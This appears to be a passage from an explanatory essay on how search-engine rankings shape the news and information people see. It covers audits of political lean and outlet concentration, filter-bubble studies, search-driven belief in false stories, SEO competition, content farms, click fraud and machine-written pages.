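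None of these researchers observed this kind of selection in a working product. The nearest documented case is Google's work on ads blindness, in which operators chose changes for their lasting effect on users' willingness to click ads. But they did it openly, and the effect came largely from showing fewer and better ads, which users probably preferred.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on another platform, in which a temporary campaign to promote a social good changed what users did. The recommender was trained on their new behaviour and showed them a different mixture of content, and they stayed more engaged after the campaign ended. This is evidence that a short-lived change in behaviour can become lasting through what a system learns from it. But nobody had selected the recommender for that effect, and the campaign may have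 revealed interests that people already had, since engagement data look much the same whether the interests are old or new.

### How far does this apply to search?

A search query states a preference. When our cat owner types "vacuum cleaner for a small apartment with pets", she says what she wants, whereas a feed has to predict it from what she did before. Google's raters can judge a page against her query without waiting to see whether anybody clicks. If she finds her answer in ten seconds and leaves, the search may have worked perfectly, but a platform would usually count a ten-second visit to its feed as a failure.

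The gap between engagement and value is therefore probably smaller in search. Pandu Nayak described this gap when he testified that users clicked on clickbait headlines for pages that raters thought were bad. The gap should matter most for broad queries, such as a politician's name, where hundreds of pages match the words and the most provocative title can attract the most clicks. An engagement metric can distort little for a query like "Amazon", because most users want Amazon's own site.

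A search engine also has less to gain from changing people's tastes, because they choose the subject. Making someone fonder of angry politics won't produce more clicks on vacuum cleaner reviews. But its results can affect what people search for. In Microsoft's experiment, the most affected users shifted towards navigational queries such as "facebook", and their click-through rate recovered. Although nobody had trained it to do so, the worse ranking had made its users' searches easier to predict by discouraging difficult ones.

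Search suggestions make search more like a feed. If the results page offers the cat owner a question she hadn't thought of and she clicks it, Google logs another query, even though she came with only one need. That query counts the same whether the suggestion helped her or only distracted her, which matters when executives want more queries, as they did at Google in 2019.

Google also runs a feed called Discover, which shows articles and videos in its mobile app and on many Android phones. Google chooses them largely based on a person's past activity. Users don't type a query, so raters have none to judge the articles against, and someone who closes the feed after a few seconds has probably found nothing they wanted. The reasons for trusting engagement less in feeds than in search therefore apply to Discover.

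The experiments on feeds covered Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and X, so their figures don't necessarily apply to Discover. Much of what they measured was hostility in posts by ordinary users and activists, while Discover relies heavily on publishers. The difference between clicking something and being glad to have seen it is more likely to apply to Discover too. A headline that hides the main fact can attract someone who wasn't looking for the story, and she may realise only after clicking that she didn't want to read it.

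## What have search rankings done to the news and information people see?

The experiments on voters described earlier used results pages that put one candidate's supporters first. To find out whether real results are that one-sided, researchers run audits, in which programs enter the same queries into a search engine from many clean browsers and save the results. Makhortykh, Rorhbach and colleagues (2025), in *Search engines in polarized media environment*, audited Google and Bing from June to November 2024, around the US presidential election. Their programs searched from several states for the candidates' names and for neutral phrases such as "elections united states", and collected 305,901 results.

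Most of the results were from news outlets. Roughly half of the outlets leaned left, according to the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check, and between 15% and 35% leaned right. Fox News was the only right-leaning outlet among the ten that appeared most often. The candidate named in the query made a smaller difference. In the monthly searches, left-leaning outlets supplied about 61% of Bing's news results for Democratic candidates and 53% for Republican ones, and Google's organic results also included more left-leaning outlets for Democratic candidates than for neutral phrases. In the daily searches just before and after the election, naming a Democrat made no significant difference on Google, but naming a Republican made left-leaning outlets less likely to appear.

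These results are much more mixed than the laboratory rankings. But an outlet's rating is a poor guide to a single article, and the audit didn't measure whether the articles favoured a candidate.

*Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (Hernandes and Corsi, 2024) compared the results in Google's News tab with articles in Media Cloud, a database of what news sites publish. Google's results leaned slightly further left in both the UK and the US, but the audit can't show why. In the US, an outlet's politics didn't predict how many results it had once the researchers allowed for its popularity, so part of the reason may be that Google favours well-known national outlets, more of which lean left. That can't be the whole explanation, because right-leaning outlets also tended to appear lower in the US results than equally popular left-leaning ones. The researchers had political ratings for only 41%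 of the outlets, although these supplied 72% of the results.

### The same few outlets

Hernandes and Corsi collected their main data over three weeks in March 2024, using 2,298 queries that were popular in Brazil, the UK or the US. The results came from 4,296 outlets, but about 90 of them (2.1%) supplied half the results.

| Country | Outlets that appeared | Share of results from the top four | Share from the top ten |
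|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 1,226 | 16% | 29% |
| UK | 1,478 | 21% | 36% |
| US | 2,189 | 12% | 21% |

A reader would hardly notice this on a single page, since 40% of the queries returned no outlet twice, but outlets do repeat across queries. Someone who looks up a football match and later a minister's resignation may see ten different outlets each time, with several of them on both pages.

No outlet dominates Google's news results, but most outlets have a tiny share of them, so how concentrated the results look depends on the measure. The Gini coefficient is 0 when every outlet has the same number of results and approaches 1 when one outlet has nearly all of them. If one outlet had seven results and three others had one each, it would be 0.45. Google's news results had a Gini coefficient of 0.82, but half of the outlets appeared five times or fewer, which pushes the coefficient up. The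 Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the shares, depends mostly on the largest outlets. It was only 0.005, the same as if 200 outlets had equal shares.

Earlier audits found the same pattern in other parts of Google. In 2019 Daniel Trielli and Nicholas Diakopoulos studied the "Top Stories" box on the results page. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, lists the box's five leading sources as CNN, the New York Times, The Verge, the Guardian and the Washington Post. *Auditing News Curation Systems* (2019) reports another 2019 study, in which five outlets supplied 49% of 1,653 stories recommended by Google News. The audits used different queries and products, so they can't show whether concentration has risen since. *Problematic Machine Behavior* also describes an exception, an audit suggesting that Google used the third position in Top Stories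 to try out unfamiliar sources. This resembles the partly random ranking that Pandey and colleagues had proposed to help new pages.

Some of the concentration would exist under any ranking, because large newsrooms publish more. Hernandes and Corsi found that each additional article an outlet published on a topic raised its chance of appearing in the results by about 10%. Google also ranks recent articles higher. Those in first place were 13 hours old on average, compared with 17 hours for those in sixth place or lower. A small outlet can benefit by publishing first, but a large one has the resources to do so more often.

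More popular outlets also appeared in more results. Each additional point on a public imitation of Google's PageRank went with 14 more results, although popularity explained only 7% of the variation between outlets. Popular outlets were more reliable on average, but there were clear exceptions. The Daily Mail appeared second most often in the UK, yet its credibility score was 0.38, half the Guardian's.

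Comparing two search engines in the same language better shows how much the ranking system matters. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) examined the sources cited in the answers that language models write on results pages. A single website supplied 27.1% of the sources in Baidu's Chinese answers, while the most-cited site in Google's Chinese answers supplied 6.6%. The Gini coefficient, which is higher when citations are more concentrated, was 0.895 for Baidu and 0.500 for Google. Both companies could draw on Chinese-language pages, so language alone doesn't explain the difference. It could come from the pages each company indexes or from how its system chooses among them.

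### Do different people get different results?

In 2011 the writer Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" for the idea that websites learn what people like and stop showing them anything else. If Google did this with politics, a Democrat and a Republican who typed the same query would each see results that suited their own views.

A 2013 audit cited by Hernandes and Corsi found that personalisation changed 11.7% of Google's results on average, or about one link on a page of ten. Much of this depended on the user's location. Logging in to a Google account could also change the order of results, as could a recent search. After Hernandes and Corsi searched for train tickets to Manchester, the results of a search for "best pizza places" from Cambridge included one connected with Manchester, even in a private browsing window. Ten minutes later, that result had gone. They found no such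 effect in the News tab.

Studies disagree on whether a user's politics affects their search results. *Digital Gatekeeping* (2025) describes earlier studies that found no significant effect and later ones that found some, especially in the top news listings. The paper tested combinations of user characteristics on several search engines, because characteristics that matter little one at a time might add up. It reports evidence of tailored results for queries about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

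Search engines constantly run A/B tests, so two identical browsers can receive different results without any personalisation. Makhortykh and colleagues therefore ran 20 copies of each search from every location. They found that the state a search came from had little effect on the organic results, although the news box above them varied more. The 2019 study of Google News also found that people with different politics in different places received very similar recommendations.

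A reader in Texas and a reader in California are more likely to see the same outlets than opposing ones. This should ease worries about filter bubbles, but it also means an outlet that Google ranks low loses readers everywhere at once. The differences in search results that auditors measure most consistently come from the ranking system's use of location, which people often want when they search for a shop or a restaurant.

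### What Google showed and what people clicked

A program with an empty browsing history is a poor substitute for someone who has used Google for ten years. In *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) studied real users during the 2018 and 2020 US elections. Volunteers answered a survey about their politics and installed a browser extension that saved the Google results pages they saw. According to Northeastern University, the version published in 2023 covered results from 275 people in 2018 and 418 in 2020, slightly fewer than the preprint.

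The researchers distinguished the links Google showed people (exposure) from the pages people visited straight after a search (follows). They also recorded everything people visited in the browser, whether or not they got there through Google (engagement).

Each news site's score depends on who shared it on Twitter, and ranges from −1 (only Democrats) to 1 (only Republicans). Links near the top of a results page counted more. The table shows the difference in average score between strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

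| News sites | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown by Google | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Followed from Google | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited by any route | 0.206 | 0.134 |

In 2020, the gap in what Google showed people was only slightly larger than the difference between the Washington Post and the New York Times. The gap in everything people visited was as large as the difference between Fox News and Breitbart, which is further to the right.

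In 2020, the partisan gap in news was 2.6 times as large in what users chose to click as in what Google's results pages showed them. If Google had put people in filter bubbles, the two gaps should have been about the same size. The small gap in results was itself partly due to what users searched for. Strong Republicans saw slightly more right-leaning news than independents, but this difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the words people had typed. Just 7% of participants made 90% of the visits to unreliable news sites that followed a Google search that year.

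The design can only detect differences between people. If Google moved every left-leaning outlet up two places for everyone, the average scores of both groups would shift, but the gap between them would hardly change. If it omitted an outlet from everyone's results, that outlet would not appear in the exposure data. The study is strong evidence against political filter bubbles on Google in those years, but it can't show whether the ranking everyone shared was balanced.

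Google's part and the user's part are also harder to separate than they appear in the table. People choose what to click from an ordered list, and the Powermeter experiment showed how strongly the order affects that choice. They choose what to type, but Google's suggestions and earlier results can influence what they type. Controlling for the query removes this influence from the comparison along with the user's own preferences. And because Google learns from clicks, users' past choices helped produce the results they saw.

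Other gaps are more practical. The researchers scored whole websites, so they couldn't see differences between articles on the same site, and they recorded nothing on phones. One of them, Katherine Ognyanova, said that the finding "doesn't let platforms like Google off the hook", according to Rutgers University's *Are Search Engines Bursting the Filter Bubble?*

### Looking up a false story

Media literacy guides often advise people to search online when they doubt a story. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) tested this advice in five experiments in the United States. Participants judged whether popular news articles were true, and six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles. The table shows how much searching changed the share of "true" ratings, in percentage points.

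| Articles | Comparison | False articles rated true | True articles rated true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 48 hours old | People asked to search and people not asked | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| Less than 48 hours old | Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| Same articles, 3 to 6 months later | Same people before and after searching | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| About COVID-19 | Same people before and after searching | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
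| Less than 72 hours old, using Google | People required to search and people not required | +10.7 | +15.0 |

In the first experiment, the share of people who believed a false article rose from about 30% to 36%. In the second, 17.6% of those who had correctly called an article false or misleading changed their answer to "true" after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had believed it changed their answer the other way.

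The three middle experiments didn't include people who rated an article twice without searching, so some of the change may come from thinking about the article again. The first and last experiments avoid this problem because they randomly assigned people to search or not. In both, searching increased belief in true articles more than in false ones, so people became slightly better at telling the two apart even though they also believed more false stories. Since most of the news people read is true, someone who looked everything up could end up with more correct beliefs overall, but searching could still mislead them about a false story.

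In the last experiment, Aslett and colleagues used a browser extension to record people's top ten Google results. Among people checking a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those checking a true one. People who got at least a tenth of their results from unreliable news sites were more likely to believe false articles than people who hadn't searched, but those who saw only very reliable sites were not. Aslett and colleagues say this comparison doesn't prove that the poor results caused the belief, because they didn't assign the results at random. Someone already inclined to believe a story might type a query that finds more support for it.

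Search results depended heavily on what people typed. About 9% of queries copied the article's headline or web address, and 77% of these returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. The pattern remained when the researchers left out the original article. People with less experience judging online information were more likely to copy the headline.

One false article claimed that lockdowns and vaccine mandates could cause an "engineered famine" in the United States. Of the searches that included "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of those that used "famine" without "engineered" did. Reliable outlets had little reason to use the phrase. Researchers call a query for which the web has few credible pages a data void. Publishers of poor-quality news can create one by repeating an unusual phrase and copying each other's stories, which makes it look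 as though several sources have confirmed a single claim. The immediate causes here were the query and the available pages, which a ranking system that rewards close matches brought together.

Other studies have found that searching helps. In 2021, *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* reported that online searches reduced mistaken beliefs on average. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, a 2023 study of 104 people, participants' average credibility rating for the content of misleading videos fell from 2.2 to 1.9 after they searched. Well-known myths may be easier to check than new stories because fact-checkers have had time to write about them. But time alone isn't enough, because many false stories are never fact-checked, and the third experiment by Aslett and colleagues found about the same increase in false beliefs months after publication.

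### Narrow questions

A query can also be one-sided without containing anything false. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, asked 768 people for their opinions on six subjects, including caffeine and nuclear energy, and then what they would search for to learn more. Depending on the subject, between 9% and 34% of the queries leaned towards one answer. The queries tended to lean towards what people already believed, but only slightly. Even for the subject where prior belief and query direction were most strongly correlated, at 0.24, belief explained only about 6% of the variation in query direction.

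Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to search Google for either "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' opinions differed by 1.39 standard deviations. The differences were significant for all six topics tested, and the smallest was 0.29 standard deviations, for future crime rates.

To test whether the wording of the query influenced people directly, the researchers showed 251 people identical results about caffeine but told different groups that the results came from different queries. The groups' opinions did not differ significantly, so the effect seems to have come from the results rather than the wording.

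What people searched for also affected a real choice. Among 346 students in the Netherlands, 52% of those who had searched for caffeine's health benefits chose a caffeinated energy drink over a decaffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks.

These experiments show the effect of a one-sided query, but most people don't type one. In another test, half of the participants searched for caffeine in their own words and half used "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among those who used their own words, people whose initial opinion was one point higher on the seven-point scale ended with an opinion 0.64 points higher on average. With the balanced query, the difference was 0.55 points. People's own queries helped preserve their opinions, but most of the link between old and new opinions remained even when everyone saw balanced results.

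Getting users to correct the problem themselves had limited success. A second search made no significant difference. But asking people beforehand how the opposite query might have changed their opinion roughly halved the gap between those who searched for benefits and those who searched for risks, from 1.67 points to 0.87.

Leung and Urminsky built a search engine that broadened results without any effort from users. It secretly alternated between Google's results for the user's own query and its results for a balanced one. The average opinion of caffeine was 4.72 with the mixed results and 4.22 with the ordinary ones. In a similar test on how thinking changes with age, balanced results again shifted opinions. In both tests, people rated the broader results about as useful and relevant as the ordinary ones.

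This suggests that a search engine could show a wider range of pages without annoying its users. But people gave their ratings after one search, and an operator would also want to know whether they came back. The researchers also didn't test whether people's new opinions were more accurate. Leung told Biz New Orleans that her team still needs to find out when broader results would expose people to more inaccurate content.

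People narrow what they see by how they word their searches, and the ranking system can reinforce this. People who type "caffeine health risks" will mostly click pages about risks, and a system that learns from those clicks will favour such pages the next time. Each user gets a relevant answer to her question, even if another question would have told her more.

### When deniers answer the question

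For some questions, showing both sides would make the results worse. In December 2016 the journalist Carole Cadwalladr reported in the Observer, a British newspaper, that Google's first result for "did the holocaust happen" was a page on the neo-Nazi website Stormfront that listed reasons to believe the Holocaust had not happened. Google had suggested the question after she typed the first few letters.

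Google initially said that listing hate sites in its results didn't mean it endorsed them, and it left the page in place. Later that month it changed its ranking system to favour more credible pages, and the Stormfront page lost first place. In April 2017 Ben Gomes, who later became head of search, announced wider changes. Google had told its raters to mark down hoaxes and offensive or misleading pages, and had adjusted its signals to favour authoritative ones. He said that about 0.25% of daily queries had been returning offensive or clearly misleading content. With at least two trillion searches a year, that would be roughly 14 million queries a day.

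The available pages were part of the problem. Historians and museums wrote about how the Holocaust happened and who was responsible, and had little reason to title a page with the question of whether it happened at all. Deniers did use that question in their titles, so their pages closely matched searches that asked it and had little competition.

But pages about the history of the Holocaust existed, and Google could rank them higher once it gave more weight to authority, so the ranking system was also at fault. Changing the raters' instructions was a sensible remedy because Google uses their judgements to train parts of the system and to test changes to it. Clicks would have been a poor guide, since many people who ask this question may want to read the denial.

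### Pictures of people at work

Search results can also affect what people believe about social groups. In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), Matthew Kay, Cynthia Matuszek and Sean Munson compared image results for various jobs with US employment statistics. Women made up 27% of American chief executives but 11% of the people in the image results for "CEO". The difference was much smaller for many other jobs.

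The researchers then changed the proportion of women in the image results they showed people, and asked them to estimate the percentage of workers in each job who were women. People's estimates moved from their earlier ones towards what they had seen, with the images determining about 7% of the new estimate on average. Someone who had guessed 50% and then saw a page on which 20% of the people were women would lower her estimate by about two points. That is a small change from one page, and the experiment doesn't show whether repeated searches add to it.

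The researchers set the proportions themselves, so this is good evidence that image results can affect judgements, but it doesn't show why Google's results were skewed. The photographs available on the web are one likely cause. Users' preferences may be another, because participants gave higher ratings to results that matched the stereotype of a job. A ranking system trained on such preferences could exaggerate a stereotype already present in the photographs.

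### Which effects have causal evidence?

Randomized experiments support the claims that a one-sided query can change opinions, that looking up a false story can increase belief in it, and that the people shown in image results can affect estimates of who does a job. Audits can also show that location changes the results, if the programs they use differ only in location. The evidence that a few outlets dominate the news results, or that those results lean left, is descriptive. To find out how much the learned ranking contributes, researchers would have to change it for some readers and compare what they and other readers read over several months, which only the company running the search engine can easily do.

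*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses an experiment that the Washington Post ran on its own search tool with 37,561 readers in October and November 2024. Some readers saw ordinary search results, while others also saw a generated answer above the results, which cited up to five articles. The researchers conclude that the answers spread readers' attention over a wider range of articles and gave them more articles in common. Both can happen if each person comes across more articles than before.

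The randomisation was imperfect because the share of readers who got the answers varied from day to day and the two groups differed slightly before their first search. Adjusting for these differences barely changed the estimates. But every article came from the Washington Post, so the experiment can't show whether such answers would send readers to a wider range of outlets.

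## How do publishers and spammers respond to the ranking?

A website owner can earn money by showing readers advertisements or through affiliate links, which send readers to a shop that pays the owner a commission if they buy something. Suppose a vacuum cleaner review in first place gets 1,000 readers a month, 5% of them buy a $200 machine through its link, and the shop pays a 4% commission. The owner earns $400 a month. In the Powermeter experiment, moving the first result down one place reduced its clicks by 44%, which would cut the owner's income to $224 a month. Buying twelve vacuum cleaners to test would cost $2,400, or six months' commission in first place, while rewriting the title costs almost nothing. If either would move the review up one place, the owner has little reason to do the tests.

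Her competitors face the same choice. If they all skip the tests, users can only choose among reviews that repeat the manufacturers' claims. A ranking system can't learn from their clicks that a review based on tests would have been better, because nobody has written one.

*Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that at least 80% of web pages use some form of search engine optimisation. It also cites a study of medical websites in which people judged the more heavily optimised pages to show less expertise.

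Some of what publishers do to rank higher helps readers. As phones became popular, Google told website owners that it would rank mobile-friendly pages higher for searches on phones. It also gave them a tool for making pages load faster, according to notes published by the US Department of Justice from a 2025 call with Google's Pandu Nayak. Anyone who opens such a page benefits, even if they didn't find it through Google. Nayak was defending his company and gave no figures, and websites had their own reasons to serve people on phones. But speed is fairly safe for a search engine to encourage because website owners can hardly fake it, whereas they can fake expertise by inventing an author.

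### Why publishers copy the page above them

Search engines mostly rank pages by how likely they are to be relevant. Under standard assumptions, this is the best policy if the pages never change, but it can fail once publishers respond to it.

Suppose 60 of every 100 people who search for "vacuum cleaner" want one for pet hair, the other 40 want a quiet one, and only first place brings in money. A page about pet hair is more likely to be relevant, so it ranks above a page about noise. Two competing publishers will both write about pet hair, and the 40 people who want a quiet vacuum cleaner will find nothing useful. Neither publisher can gain by being the only one to switch topics, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (2018) proves that in its model of relevance ranking, publishers who keep making edits that improve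 their own results always reach an equilibrium. According to *Competitive Retrieval* (2024), there may be no equilibrium when publishers compete for several queries at once, and they could keep rewriting their pages forever.

Publishers don't know the ranking formula, so the pages at the top are their best clue to what it favours. In *Driving the Herd*, Goren and Tennenholtz (2021) tested how strongly people follow this clue. A hundred students wrote texts of up to 150 words for 30 queries and revised them over five rounds, with bonus marks for ranking well. In some competitions, the researchers put a text of their own in first place regardless of its score. For the query "barbados", one planted text described only the flag and another only tourist activities. The students' texts became much more similar to the planted text they saw than to the one they didn't. When the planted text was irrelevant,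 such as one about pirates instead of the island's history, the students' texts became less relevant too.

The planted texts show that the top position itself caused the copying. But the students could compete only by editing a short text, while a website can also rely on its reputation. And no reader could punish the students for writing a bad page.

Language models may copy even more. In *CSP*, Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025) found that models in simulated competitions reduced the variety of the texts more than students had. But all the models in a competition were copies of the same small model with different personas, which may explain some of the similarity. Websites written with many different models might vary more.

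A search engine can counteract the narrowing by choosing more varied results. One common method, xQuAD, fills one position at a time. If each page either fully meets a need or doesn't meet it at all, the score is

score = λ × (share of users the page serves) + (1 − λ) × (share it serves whom no higher page serves).

The constant λ sets how much relevance counts compared with variety. With λ = 0.5 and a pet-hair page already in first place, a second pet-hair page scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.3. A page about quiet machines scores 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.4, and takes second place. If second place earns some money, one publisher has a reason to write about quiet machines.

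Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification*, found that when a search engine diversifies its results with xQuAD or another common method, publishers may never reach an equilibrium and may keep rewriting their pages to improve their rank. They also describe a way to design diversified rankings under which publishers do settle, but their model assumes that publishers know exactly how the ranking works.

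### The content farms of 2011

In the late 2000s, several companies built businesses on publishing articles about whatever people searched for. Demand Media, which owned eHow, chose topics using data on search queries and advertising prices, then paid freelancers small fees to write the articles. Critics called such sites content farms.

In his 2025 call, Nayak described a signal called Anchor, which measured a page's quality partly by how many other pages linked to it. He said site owners built large websites full of useless content to catch searches and show advertisements, and Google's engineers had to develop new signals to promote better pages. Counting links didn't stop these sites, possibly because a large website can supply many links to its own pages.

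In February 2011 Google released a change, later known as Panda, that moved many low-quality sites down. The company said it noticeably affected 11.8% of US queries. Two of its engineers, Amit Singhal and Matt Cutts, told Wired that they had first asked outside testers questions such as whether they would trust a site with their credit card details. They then looked for signals that matched the answers. The testers had looked at the sites and had no stake in their links or clicks.

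### A year of product searches

Bevendorff and colleagues studied a later form of the same business. They collected the top 20 results for 7,392 queries such as "best headphones" and "best anvils" from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which shows Google's results. They did this first in August 2022, then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. For comparison, they used ChatNoir, a research search engine that ranks popular pages with the old word-matching formula BM25. They also categorized the most frequently appearing sites by hand.

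| Search engine | Results with affiliate links | Spam among the most frequent sites |
|---|---|---|
| Google, through Startpage | 29% | 4 of 45 |
| Bing | 42% | 14 of 62 |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 19 of 62 |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 1 of 30 |

In a large sample of English-language pages, only 2.35% had affiliate links. But someone who searches for the best headphones wants reviews, which often carry such links, so a good search engine would return a higher share of pages with affiliate links than a random sample contains. ChatNoir's results are a fairer comparison, but still imperfect because ChatNoir searches fewer pages and spammers don't try to rank on it.

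Pages had, on average, about one more affiliate link for every five places higher they ranked. The correlation between rank and the average number of links at each position was −0.99, but this is little help in predicting where a particular page will rank. Higher-ranked pages also had more repetitive vocabulary, which Bevendorff and colleagues treat as a sign of lower quality. This measure is doubtful because longer texts naturally repeat more words, and the higher-ranked pages were also longer.

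Google released eleven substantial ranking updates during the study. After them, several spam sites disappeared and the number of affiliate links fell, but it rose gradually between updates. By the end, Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam than at the start. Bing started out worse but improved more. Between February and August 2023, the number of links on its most heavily monetised pages fell by almost 70%. However, the vocabulary in the results became more repetitive on all the search engines.

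The headline of 404 Media's *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find* claims more than the study showed, because the study covered one type of query for one year and couldn't compare Google with its results from ten years earlier. It also didn't measure whether people found good products. It does show that spam can return after an update removes it. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) found that five Google updates had no large effect on the average quality of the websites in its sample, although an average can hide changes for particular queries.

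### Fake clicks and borrowed reputations

Click fraud usually means faking clicks on advertisements, often to use up a competitor's budget. People also fake clicks on organic results to make a page look popular to the ranking system. In 2014 the SEO consultant Rand Fishkin asked his Twitter followers to search for "IMEC Lab" and click on a page from his blog. The page rose from seventh place to first within hours. He had no control group, so something else could have caused the rise, but few people normally searched for the phrase.

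Rare queries are the easiest to manipulate. On a logarithmic signal like those described earlier, 90 fake clicks help a page with 10 real ones as much as 90,000 would help a page with 10,000. But a rare query brings few readers, which limits what the spammer can earn.

A search engine can ignore repeated clicks from one device or from visitors who behave unlike ordinary users. It can also limit how much clicks count and rely partly on human raters, as Google does. Google has published little about how it detects fake clicks, so outsiders can't tell how many get through.

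Spammers can also exploit a reputation that someone else has built. *GEOHunter* (2026) cites earlier research on promotional text injected into reputable Chinese websites. Other spammers take over abandoned sites, whose old links may still help them rank. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) found that CGS.org, once the website of the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies, now hosts blog posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. They also found 32 nearly identical blogs that had no advertisements or affiliate links but linked to sites that pay a Russian network for links to improve their rank.

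In "parasite SEO", a page is placed on a reputable site to improve its ranking, usually with the site owner's cooperation. A payday lender might pay a newspaper to host a page, hoping that Google will rank the page higher because of the newspaper's name. Google penalises this practice and argues in *Defending Search users from "Parasite SEO" spam* that its policy protects smaller sites that compete with their own content. The European Commission is investigating whether the policy unfairly demotes news publishers for a legitimate way of earning money. Google replies that the investigation could reward bad actors and make search results worse.

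Legitimate publishers can be hard to tell apart from spammers. In the product-review study, magazines were the most common kind of site to enter the top 30 for the first time, and many seemed to profit from a separate section of low-quality reviews. When two of the researchers sorted the sites independently, they disagreed in seven cases about whether a site was a magazine or a review farm.

### Machine-written pages

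Language models have made content farms much cheaper to run. He and Govindan found 18 mostly machine-written sites, with more than 290,000 posts in total, that shared one advertising account. Each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to a single invented author with a generated portrait. The account was with AdSense, Google's service for placing advertisements on other people's websites, so Google could earn money from pages that its ranking engineers would want to demote.

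Spammers can build large networks of pages even on free hosting. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) describes one on Google's Firebase service whose web addresses contained phrases such as the Slovak for "how to get rich". Its pages were incoherent fragments copied from other sites, but they made up 5.3% of a collection of Slovak web text for training language models.

Estimates of how much of the web is machine-written depend heavily on which pages researchers count. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector called Open Pangram on English pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same detector and a second one, corrects for both detectors' errors and includes other languages. The SEO company Graphite studied new articles (Axios, *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*,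 2026) and pages that rank highly on Google (eWeek, *AI Now Writes Half of the Internet, but Still Ranks Behind Humans*). He and Govindan classified whole sites from Bing's results for 10,000 how-to queries.

| Pages or sites counted | Machine-written share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| English pages, July 2026 | 10% | Bestvater and colleagues |
| English pages published since ChatGPT's release | More than a third | Bestvater and colleagues |
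| Pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% | Visokay and colleagues |
| Pages on the best-linked sites, August 2026 | 11.6% | Visokay and colleagues |
| Pages on the least-linked sites, August 2026 | 27.5% | Visokay and colleagues |
| New English articles since early 2025 | About half | Axios |
| Top-ranking pages on Google | 14% | eWeek |
| Sites in Bing's how-to results, 2025 | 13.6% | He and Govindan |

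Most of these counts include pages that people edited with a language model as well as pages that a model wrote from scratch. The correction for text that the detectors miss probably explains some of the gap between 10% and 24%, and excluding very short pages may explain some too. Differences in language don't explain it, because machine-written text is more common in English than in other languages.

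Machine-written articles make up half of new articles but only 14% of top-ranking pages, according to Graphite. This gap is weak evidence that Google filters out most machine-written articles. Many top-ranking pages date from before ChatGPT, so the share would be lower even if Google ignored who wrote them. A fair test would compare top-ranking new pages with new pages overall. Links may protect Google's results to some extent, because the best-linked sites have the least machine-written text.

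Bing seems to have done little to push such sites down. They had a median position of 12th in its top 20 results, compared with 11th for other sites, and 43.8% of the queries had at least one in the top ten. Bing may still have kept others out of the top 20. The researchers could classify only about 18,000 of the 59,000 sites they found, mostly because the rest had too little suitable text. Their detector also misses the output of newer models. It identified none of the 67 test sites they built with the website builder Wix in September 2026.

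Machine-written pages are not necessarily bad. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal and colleagues, 2026) found no significant evidence that the spread of such text had made the web less accurate or less varied in style. For our cat owner, a clear summary of real tests may be more useful than a rambling review by someone who has used only one vacuum cleaner. But someone still has to do the tests, and a publisher who can produce thousands of pages without them has even less reason to pay for them.

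Learned rankings may also favour machine-written text. He and Govindan cite experiments in which neural ranking models ranked it above human-written text, while word-matching formulas did not. If large search engines have the same bias, publishers have another reason to use language models, and each new version of the ranking will learn from a web with more machine-written text.

### One update and 79 news sites

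Publishers who do nothing to game the ranking still depend on it. Between 11 and 29 December 2025, Google rolled out its fourth major update of the year. Digiday's *Media Briefing* checked 79 US news sites in an index from the SEO company Sistrix and found that 29 (about 37%) had become more visible in Google's results and the rest less visible. Mashable gained 36.8% and Substack 30%, while Newsweek lost 59% and the New York Post 45.6%.

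The index estimates how prominently a site appears in search results and doesn't count visitors. A site could lose half its score on queries that had brought it few readers, and Digiday says the effect on traffic was still unclear. The largest fall, 71% for MSNBC, may have little to do with the update. The channel had renamed itself MS NOW the month before and moved to a new web address, so some of its visibility may have shifted to the new address.

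Search traffic was already falling before the update. Digiday cites figures from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that visits from Google's organic results to more than 2,500 sites fell by a third in the year to November 2025. Generated answers may account for some of that decline.

Nobody outside Google knows exactly why certain sites gained. Aleyda Solís, an SEO consultant, found that narrowly specialised sites tended to gain on general ones. Another consultant, Michael King, said that many untrustworthy foreign news sites had disappeared, which would be an improvement for readers. But one publishing executive couldn't find a pattern even among the company's own sites, and called spending too much time on such changes a "fool's errand".

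Many publishers now focus more on subscriptions than on page views. This makes them less dependent on the ranking, but it works only for sites that readers want to return to. He and Govindan found links for subscriptions or donations on 3.1% of mostly machine-written sites, compared with 8.6% of other sites. If publishers with loyal readers put less effort into search, those that depend on one-off visits will make up more of the sites competing for the top results.

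## What happens to the loop when the search engine writes the answer itself?

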